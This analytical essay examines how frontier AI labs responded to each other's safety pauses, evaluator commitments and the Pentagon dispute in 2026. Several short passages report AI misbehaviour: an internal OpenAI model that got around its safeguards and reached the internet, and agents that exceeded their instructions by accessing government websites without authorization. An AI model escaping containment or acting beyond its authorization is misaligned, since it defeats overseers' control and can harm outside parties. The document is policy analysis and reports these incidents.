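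"Roon", a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, gave the most direct credit. He called the two companies' announcements a possible "success story" for the July letter, and added that next time the companies should act before there was any "absurd" loss of control. He was praising a rival as well as his supposed employer, but he risked little by doing so because OpenAI had gone first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the standards organization Guidelight, called the slowdowns a good first step but wanted them to be predictable and verifiable across all frontier developers.

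### September: praise, then a second pause

Pressure on both companies grew in September. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, though he believed the company was trying its best.

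When Altman praised Amodei's plan to let in evaluators, he was praising a competitor for going in a direction that OpenAI was already considering. He said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and other evidence supports this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had already called for caution in a public essay, which Amodei's essay links to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September, citing Bloomberg, that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a recent staff meeting.

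Amodei had also made the essay easy to agree with. He described the Hugging Face attack in alarming terms, but said it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure. He said that similar, less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it. If he had used the attack to win customers from OpenAI, Altman would have found it much harder to reply with praise.

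Of the three chief executives who responded, only Altman praised a particular commitment and promised to match it. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the general call to slow down. Their endorsements did not oblige xAI or Google DeepMind to do anything, and neither man said much about whether Anthropic had made a sacrifice.

OpenAI only partly kept its promise, because the evaluator programme it began in November is narrower than Anthropic's. By then, the White House Accord, signed on 29 September, had encouraged similar arrangements across the industry, so Altman's promise was no longer the only thing pushing OpenAI to act.

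OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had also disclosed cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

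During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks but was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Parks wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release, whereas Beaumont described a delay.

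OpenAI later said that the September pause had hurt its competitive position, but it gave no figure. GPT-6.1 was an update to a model that OpenAI had released 25 days earlier and was still selling, so the company lost less by holding it back than it would have with no new model on the market. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training if it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. These circumstances give a rival some grounds for doubting how much OpenAI sacrificed, though they don't make the safety concerns false, and the escape was a good enough reason to stop.

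OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, near the end of a month in which slowing down had become popular. Beaumont attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The announcement could be seen as preparation for the meeting, but The Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing.

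Rivals' public response to the pause and the withheld model was muted. OpenAI's best evidence of restraint was that it stopped after a containment failure, which also showed that it had lost control of a model. Anthropic therefore had little reason to praise OpenAI for stopping, since the praise might have sounded sarcastic.

### The exchange of 30 November

Anthropic's six-week delay was different because no accident had preceded it. Amodei presented it as one of several voluntary steps to show that Anthropic believed in his proposals for legislation. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Internal tests had shown that the filters meant to stop misuse were not good enough for some of the stronger models, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope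 Google crushes them", 2026). Anthropic had postponed full internal use of another model to test it further.

Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 others. A normal gap between training runs would explain the delay more easily than it would explain these moves. Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time improving them by other methods, as it would have done anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that such a deception would be so blatant after a public announcement that someone would expose it.

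How much a delay hurt Anthropic competitively also depends on what OpenAI was doing. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the same post, argued that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay. By the dates alone, this is an exaggeration. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks in August and 11 days in September add up to 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic. But the numbers aren't directly comparable, because in September OpenAI stopped training and testing all its most capable models, while Anthropic put off one stage of one model. If OpenAI had recently lost several weeks, though, a delay would have put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than in the spring.

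Anthropic did credit OpenAI that day. InfoQ reports that Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to his essay that OpenAI began assessing the risks of internal training and deployment in summer 2026. Such assessments matter because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone outside has used it. They are also close to the first thing Amodei wants the law to require, so he was conceding that a competitor had been early to adopt a practice he was recommending to everyone else.

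Few concessions of this kind are so specific, and Amodei gained nothing obvious by making it. The compliment was probably easy to believe because it came from a rival. But it appeared in a footnote, and credit is worth little when few readers see it. In another footnote, Amodei wrote "We applaud" about steps the White House had taken towards cooperation with China. The government's goodwill may be worth more to Anthropic than OpenAI's goodwill.

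OpenAI's essay appeared a few hours after Amodei's. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. They proposed that developers agree on capability limits and prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. One purpose was to keep cautious labs from falling behind. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

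Altman and Brockman's essay appeared quickly, but much of its content existed before Amodei announced the delay. OpenAI had published its new safety procedures on 18 November, and on 22 November Pachocki had proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The essay used the same idea. It might have appeared that week anyway, since 30 November was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. If Altman and Brockman had finished most of it before the announcement, the lack of any mention of Anthropic's delay is weak evidence that they were unwilling to give credit.

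Pachocki's proposal could eventually make credit easier to give. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and InfoQ reports that on OpenAI's logarithmic scale the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. If all developers published scores on the same texts, a rival could say exactly where a company had stopped. But perplexity mainly tracks pretraining. A company that paused pretraining but kept improving its models through reinforcement learning might appear to have stopped when it hadn't, much the same possibility that worried Archimedes.

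Some members of the public were more critical than the companies. InfoQ quotes one user who told Altman that nobody cared, and others who suspected the two companies of giving each other useful publicity. David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, accused Amodei of regulatory capture. These reactions suggest that two rivals who announce caution on the same day may look less trustworthy than one that does so alone, though angry replies on social media are not a fair sample of opinion.

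### Did anyone exploit the delays?

A rival can exploit a delay without doing anything unusual. If Anthropic stops pretraining for six weeks and Google keeps to its existing schedule, Google gains ground, and nobody can tell whether it would have slowed down in other circumstances. Evidence of exploitation would have to be something like the rival bringing a launch forward, aiming a sales campaign at the paused company's customers, or taking a contract that the paused company had turned down.

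The clearest candidate for a developer exploiting a rival's restraint is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which came within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in February 2026. There is less evidence of exploitation in the episodes about models and training. OpenAI had delayed Astra for weeks and promised to release it as soon as it could, so releasing it three days after Anthropic disclosed its summer pause may not have been opportunistic. Altman's criticism of Mythos was also a kind of sales pitch, because it contrasted Anthropic's closed release with OpenAI's preference for wider access, but no figures show that it won OpenAI any customers.

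In this record, people at Google, Meta and xAI mostly endorsed general statements. Senior employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the July letter, and the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei in September. But when Nolan compared the summer's pauses, Anthropic was only the second leading lab to have revealed one, although The Straits Times reported that Meta had also had an AI breach. Early reports by Ortutay and Lotz on Anthropic's November delay include no response from Google, Meta or xAI.

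They may have had less to admit, either because their agents had not escaped or because they had not found out about an escape. Google also had a reason to keep quiet. It is a partner and investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor, so people might discount its praise.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not, Curi and colleagues reported. If he is right, Chinese developers will exploit any American delay whether or not American companies credit each other. Amodei estimated that Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind, so a six-week delay would cut that lead by about an eighth to a quarter if Chinese companies kept moving and other American developers paused too. If only Anthropic pauses, the US lead depends on OpenAI and Google and may not shrink. Moonshot's release of July 2025 is the only episode in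 the table that involves a Chinese developer, and its timing was too coincidental to test Bessent's claim.

### Did credit lead to any later restraint?

The most promising example is from September to November 2026. Three rival chief executives backed Amodei's call for slower progress, and one of them praised a specific commitment. Two months later, Anthropic delayed a training run without having had an accident. This is what one would expect to see if praise encourages more restraint.

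But Anthropic had other reasons to act. Its delay came shortly after METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and shortly before a change in the balance of power in Congress. Amodei linked the delay to laws he wanted, so he may have been hoping to influence legislators more than Altman. Anthropic had also held back Mythos in April, and it held back other models later despite Altman's ridicule. Because Anthropic showed restraint after both praise and mockery, it may not care very much about either.

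OpenAI's record supports the same conclusion. Anthropic did not publicly credit OpenAI's August pause, yet OpenAI paused again in September and then withheld GPT-6.1. The escape of a model and warnings from OpenAI's own researchers were enough to prompt these decisions. At both companies, the most drastic pauses followed failures, and praise from a competitor is unlikely to have changed the decision once executives knew what had happened.

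The Hugging Face attack, pressure from employees and the prospect of new laws were also affecting every developer at once. If two of them slowed down within weeks of each other, it would be almost impossible to tell from the order whether one had influenced the other.

Credit may have had a stronger effect on the person who gave it. Once Altman had publicly called Amodei's evaluator commitment a great idea and promised to do the same, OpenAI would have looked insincere if it had done nothing. That would also explain why OpenAI eventually let evaluators in on stricter terms than Anthropic's, since a narrow programme was enough to avoid the embarrassment. But the pressure came from Altman's promise, because praise alone would not have committed OpenAI to anything.

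Anthropic's next decision offers a slightly better test. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, which gives rivals several weeks to acknowledge the delay, ignore it or take advantage of it. An extension after public praise would still be ambiguous, but the evaluators inside Anthropic could ask its leaders whether rivals' reactions came up when they discussed the extension.

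## Who rewards restraint, and who penalises it?

A rival's praise benefits a developer only if recruits, customers, investors or officials treat the developer better because of it. Hardly anyone has measured that directly. There is more evidence on how these groups respond to restraint itself, which is a useful guide because people who don't value restraint have no reason to care when a competitor vouches for it.

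### Recruits

Amodei's case for a race to the top rests mostly on recruits who choose Anthropic and tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. Each of those companies learns that it lost a person it wanted because it lacked the practice, which it could not easily have found out alone. Amodei compares this mechanism to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it. He says it also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

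In this process, the candidate gives the credit privately, so a rival's praise isn't needed. But praise could help at an earlier stage, because a candidate who can't tell whether a company's safety practices are real might believe a competitor who says they are.

Mowshowitz worries that some people cite a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would make the candidate's testimony unreliable. Suppose ten people turn down OpenAI and all ten mention Anthropic's outside evaluators, but only three would have decided differently without them. OpenAI would then overestimate more than threefold how many recruits the evaluators attract. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway, since the error pushes companies towards safer practices. But a company that adopts a practice expecting ten recruits and gets three may later drop it.

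Independent hiring data are consistent with Amodei's account but don't confirm it. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic had also kept 80% of its employees at the two-year mark, compared with 67% at OpenAI. But SignalFire tracked careers, not motives, and it attributed much of Anthropic's appeal to the autonomy researchers have there. A smaller, fast-growing company also tends to hire more people from a large competitor than it loses to it, regardless of either company's approach to safety.

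The link between safety and recruitment is often just assumed. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, wrote that companies with better reputations for safe development would "probably" find it easier to attract talent and customers. They cited surveys showing that the public worries about AI, but these don't show that engineers choose employers on that basis. They also expected some kinds of safety work to improve a company's reputation more than others. Training a chatbot on human feedback makes it less likely to insult someone, which protects the company's reputation now. They expected methods for supervising much more capable systems to bring less credit because those methods aren't ready to use. If they are right, a company may earn a reputation for safety more easily from a polite product than from a model it decides not to release.

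The recruits who care most about safety may also be the hardest to please. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on the practice. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics judged Anthropic against what they considered safe, not against OpenAI, so doing somewhat better than OpenAI earned it little credit with them.

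Their criticism may still have had an effect. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one, and Nolan presents this as an attempt to address these concerns. Anthropic itself will try only 14 days. But if Nolan is right, the threat of losing this audience influenced the company at least a little, through criticism rather than credit.

### Customers

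In October 2026, Amodei published a list of ways restraint had hurt Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin thought Anthropic had avoided the real issue when it responded to the backlash after someone leaked a draft AI bill it had shared with Congress. He listed nine things that were hard to reconcile with the company's cautious image.

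*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both sides. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Anthropic had also rewritten its frontier safety framework and abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. After the White House Accord, Anthropic had said that "you can't do safety from second place".

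Amodei replied by listing nine decisions Anthropic had made in the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Three restricted sales: holding back Mythos, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China. Four exposed the company to political risk: its work for California's SB 53 safety law, its support for export controls, an essay on AI policy, and its dispute with the Pentagon. The other two were publishing long reports on its models and putting 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund.

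He dismissed some of Calvin's points, such as the spending on computing power, as ordinary business, and defended the new framework as more flexible. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the "second place" comment better. Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions involved substantial sacrifices and did not think any of them was a scheme. But he believed other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. A sacrifice that a company had to make is little evidence of its character, since a careless company in the same position would have made it too.

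Anthropic's biological safeguards show how restraint can lose customers. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to sell against Anthropic. A filter that stops someone from designing a weapon presumably also blocks some harmless research, and a competitor's sales staff can mention only the blocked research. The competitor then publicizes the restraint as a product defect instead of giving Anthropic credit for it.

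The loss on Mythos is harder to estimate. Amodei said Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. By waiting, he said, it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Harvey (2026), in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, reported in March that leaked documents described Mythos as very expensive to run, and that people paying $100 a month for Claude were already hitting their usage limits within an hour. If Anthropic was already short of computing power, it gave up less by delaying a model that needed even more.

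In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He said the aim was to protect America's lead in AI, so the restraint was more for national security than for the safety of the technology.

Anthropic did well despite this. In March, Harvey thought that the "responsible" path was proving the harder business and that OpenAI was winning on distribution. By September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, with two profitable quarters in a row. This recovery would have been difficult if customers had strongly disliked restraint, but it doesn't show that they paid for it. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025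 that businesses were already using Anthropic's models more than OpenAI's. It found that businesses chose models mainly for their performance, and it attributed much of Anthropic's success to Claude's skill at writing code.

Customers may well pay for a safe product without caring whether its developer shows restraint. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak account details, and it can notice if the model fails. A six-week delay in training mostly protects people who aren't customers of the bank or Anthropic, and the bank has to wait longer for a better model. That would explain why some of the startups Hornstein interviewed were alarmed by the promises to slow down. Testing whether any buyers reward restraint would require comparing similar models from developers that differ mainly in how much they hold back, and this market has no such natural experiment.

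### Investors

Anthropic's shares were up about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced its November delay, Nolan reported. They closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, their highest close since the flotation. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to 정 (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* ("Anthropic jumps 16% despite slowing AI development"), which mentions an interpretation that the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

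But the share price had been swinging just as widely without any news about safety. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that they fell by more than 10% on the second day of trading, while other AI shares were falling too. According to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), the shares touched $73.85 the following week, then gained more than 10% in the session before the announcement. The closing figures imply a price of about $92 that Friday, so the shares had already climbed about 24% from their low before Amodei announced the delay.

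Investors had other reasons to buy on 30 November. Technology shares were recovering, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4%. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some kinds of encryption, and Reuters then reported that the company had discovered weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in several cybersecurity companies rose between 8% and 12%. Some buyers of Anthropic's shares may have been impressed by how capable its models were, in which case the rise in its share price was partly a reward for speed.

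The delay was also less surprising than it looked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect the model better against theft. The company had also warned them that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Anyone who found this unacceptable could have chosen not to buy shares in the flotation, so those who held shares on 30 November were probably more tolerant of delays than investors in general.

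The safest conclusion is that investors did not visibly punish a six-week delay. They may have thought that a company in the lead could spare the time, or liked Amodei's proposals for laws that would slow its competitors as well. Credit from OpenAI cannot explain the jump at the opening, since Altman and Brockman's essay came out hours later and did not praise the delay. If investors do come to like restraint, a higher share price could also make it easier to recruit people who take part of their pay in stock.

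### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The government's response to Anthropic has been much harsher. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei says the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contracts had never allowed the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

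In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's current name for the Secretary of Defense), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. xAI agreed to such terms on 23 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei the next day and gave him until the 27th to accept them.

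Amodei refused on 26 February. On weapons, he argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough, and he offered to help improve them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not have ruled out the surveillance Anthropic was worried about.

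When Amodei refused, he knew that the Pentagon had threatened to cancel Anthropic's work and label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation never before applied to an American company. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the label and the use of the Act contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

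About an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

### OpenAI's support and its contract

OpenAI both defended Anthropic and took over some of its business. Altman began his own talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth met Amodei, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He told officials not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk because the label would have a chilling effect on their relations with the technology industry. On 27 February he said publicly that the Pentagon should not be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act, and referred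 to red lines "we share with Anthropic", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Hours after Anthropic's deadline, he announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

This was real support, since Altman was publicly contradicting a powerful customer during a negotiation. OpenAI repeated its opposition to the designation in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and said it had asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle things with Anthropic. But it also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's", and said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. According to Fortune (2026), some commentators saw a veiled criticism in Altman's remark that everyone should be willing to accept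 the terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what makes a limit binding. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", and it rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law allowed the use. OpenAI relied more on practical barriers. It would keep control of its safety systems, involve its staff, and run the models only in the cloud, which it argued could not power fully autonomous weapons. These barriers could work better than a contractual promise if OpenAI is willing to use them against its customer's wishes, but outsiders can't check whether it is. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, reported doubts about OpenAI's safeguards because Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic.

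OpenAI soon moved part of the way towards Anthropic's position. *Pentagon Labels Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk as OpenAI Revises Defense AI Deal* describes a backlash, after which OpenAI added language on 2 March that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. Amodei had pointed out this gap four days earlier. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement. Anthropic did not get the contract, but its refusal influenced the terms by giving critics a standard to hold OpenAI to.

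Relations between the companies still suffered. Within hours of the announcements, Amodei wrote a post for Anthropic's staff that leaked to the press, and he apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He evidently did not experience the rival's support as support, because it came with a deal that made Anthropic easier to replace.

### What did the refusal cost?

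The penalty could have gone well beyond one contract. Amodei told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected and that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. In court, however, Anthropic argued that business partners were rethinking their contracts and that the harm was immediate and irreparable (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026). Both statements may be true, since a cautious military supplier might drop Claude altogether. Anthropic also had reason to reassure its customers and to emphasise the harm in court.

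On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures with a preliminary injunction. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). In August she struck down the designation, writing that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it dangerous. She also found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company, TechSpot reported. Such an example would be aimed mainly at other developers.

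But the Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas, although Amodei had said that Anthropic never objected to particular operations. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions about regulation.

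The majority's argument also has some force outside the law. A commander can't depend on software that may refuse an order, and gains little from knowing that the supplier has principles. Restrictions that reassure a safety researcher make the product worse for a military buyer. But Hegseth could have simply bought from another supplier, which Amodei accepted was the Pentagon's right. The designation went further by stopping military contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work.

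In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thought in November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

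A penalty like this one raises the amount of credit a developer needs to hold back. In the two-developer game, a developer held back if credit from an outsider was worth more than 1. If a government takes away *g* from any developer that holds back, the credit has to be worth more than 1 + *g*. The penalty also affects developers that haven't been punished yet, since they can see what happened to the one that refused.

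Officials can think better of one company without thinking worse of another, so they seemed a promising audience for a rival's praise. That argument is weaker for the Pentagon, which was a customer as well as an authority and would need a new supplier if it lost one. Hegseth ignored Altman's appeal, even though it was direct and specific and came from a competitor with no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. OpenAI's willingness to sign probably mattered more than its objection to the label, because it made Anthropic easier to punish. OpenAI's role is easy to exaggerate, though, since xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms and could have supplied it instead.

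### Governments as rule-makers

Washington's reaction to Amodei's September essay was also hostile at first. Trump had already rejected pacing as a gift to China, and on 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, he called its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). Altman and Musk had endorsed the essay within hours of its publication, but Grech observed three days after Trump's attack that neither had defended it further. They may have preferred to lobby in private, but public agreement with a rival evidently becomes less attractive when the president opposes the rival's position.

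Two weeks later, the White House Accord encouraged the whole industry to accept the kind of evaluators Anthropic had promised to admit, which reduced Anthropic's disadvantage in having gone first. The administration had adopted one of the practices in an essay whose premise the president had ridiculed. It did not adopt the slowdown, the part that would have been hardest on developers.

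## Do safety commitments spread from one developer to another?

Less than three weeks after one company promised outside evaluation in an essay, six companies had agreed to it. Frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, spread more slowly, but the record of who borrowed what is clearer. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since written their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. Governments seem to have contributed more to this spread than rivals' praise did, and companies have copied loopholes as well as safeguards.

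### From Anthropic to xAI

| Developer | First framework | Time after Anthropic's | What the company promised if its safeguards were inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | To pause training or deployment |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months | Not to deploy "high" risk models or keep developing "critical" ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months | To put the model on hold or take other precautions |
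| Meta | February 2025 | 17 months | Not to release "high" risk models, and to stop developing "critical" ones |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 months | The draft covered only future models |

Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to offer an example others could draw on when writing their own policies. OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, three months after Anthropic's policy, with a similar structure of rising danger levels and matching safeguards. But OpenAI had told the British government in October that it was already working on such a policy. The two companies also had a common source in METR and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. METR and Karnofsky had developed the basic idea in 2023 and pitched it to developers, so some of the resemblance may come from METR rather than imitation.

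OpenAI's later borrowing is easier to prove because the company acknowledged it. In footnotes to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Meta had published its framework only two months earlier, so a latecomer can influence a company that started before it.

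These footnotes publicly credit rivals in an official document, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI objected. But the credit is for useful paperwork, and neither Anthropic nor Meta had given up a sale to produce it. Amodei's acknowledgement of OpenAI's risk assessments in November 2026 was also in a footnote. Companies seem comfortable crediting each other where specialists, but not customers, will see it.

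The copies were often weaker than the original. Meta counted a danger only if its model would "uniquely enable" it, so a capability that criminals could already get from a competitor's model might not count. xAI promised to finish its draft within three months and missed the deadline. OpenAI's second version no longer tracked persuasion as a severe risk.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much good practice had failed to spread between developers. They scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company at the median could triple its score, to 54%, by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

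The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices there would earn 75%, but the median company scored 20%. The median score for naming an executive to take charge of risk was zero, even though doing so requires no scientific advance. Companies may have copied the parts of a framework that look responsible more readily than the parts that would let someone overrule the chief executive. Low scores would also be expected in a young field. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, not what they did.

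### Reputation, governments or law?

The order in which companies acted is consistent with concern for reputation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic for researchers who worry about advanced AI, were the first to follow it. Adopting a framework also required little sacrifice in 2023, when no model was close to the most serious thresholds, so even a small gain in reputation could have justified writing one. But none of the companies has said that it acted to avoid looking worse than Anthropic, and governments were already asking for similar policies.

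Governments took the practice of publishing safety frameworks from three companies and asked other developers to adopt it. In July 2023 seven companies made safety commitments to the White House. That autumn the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind released its framework a few days before the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, where companies promised to publish their own. The Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

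Nine of the 12 frameworks appeared after the Seoul summit. The deadline for publishing was the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before, and xAI released its draft on the day the summit opened. If Meta and xAI had mainly wanted to match Anthropic's reputation, they would have had little reason to wait 17 months and then publish within days of a government deadline.

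Anticipation of law probably influenced the first frameworks less than later ones, because in 2023 nobody knew what the law would require. California's SB 53 now makes large developers publish frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also asks for frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet these requirements. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had already written a separate compliance document.

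Companies' safety frameworks also influenced legislators. Williams and Freund describe the early frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. A developer that expects laws to build on its framework has a reason to go first regardless of its rivals' opinions, because those laws may later require rivals to do what the developer already does.

A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. Many of these phrases predate SB 53, so the law can't be their original cause, but it gives lawyers a good reason to keep them. Having a separate compliance document may also help a company avoid fines for missing its more ambitious goals.

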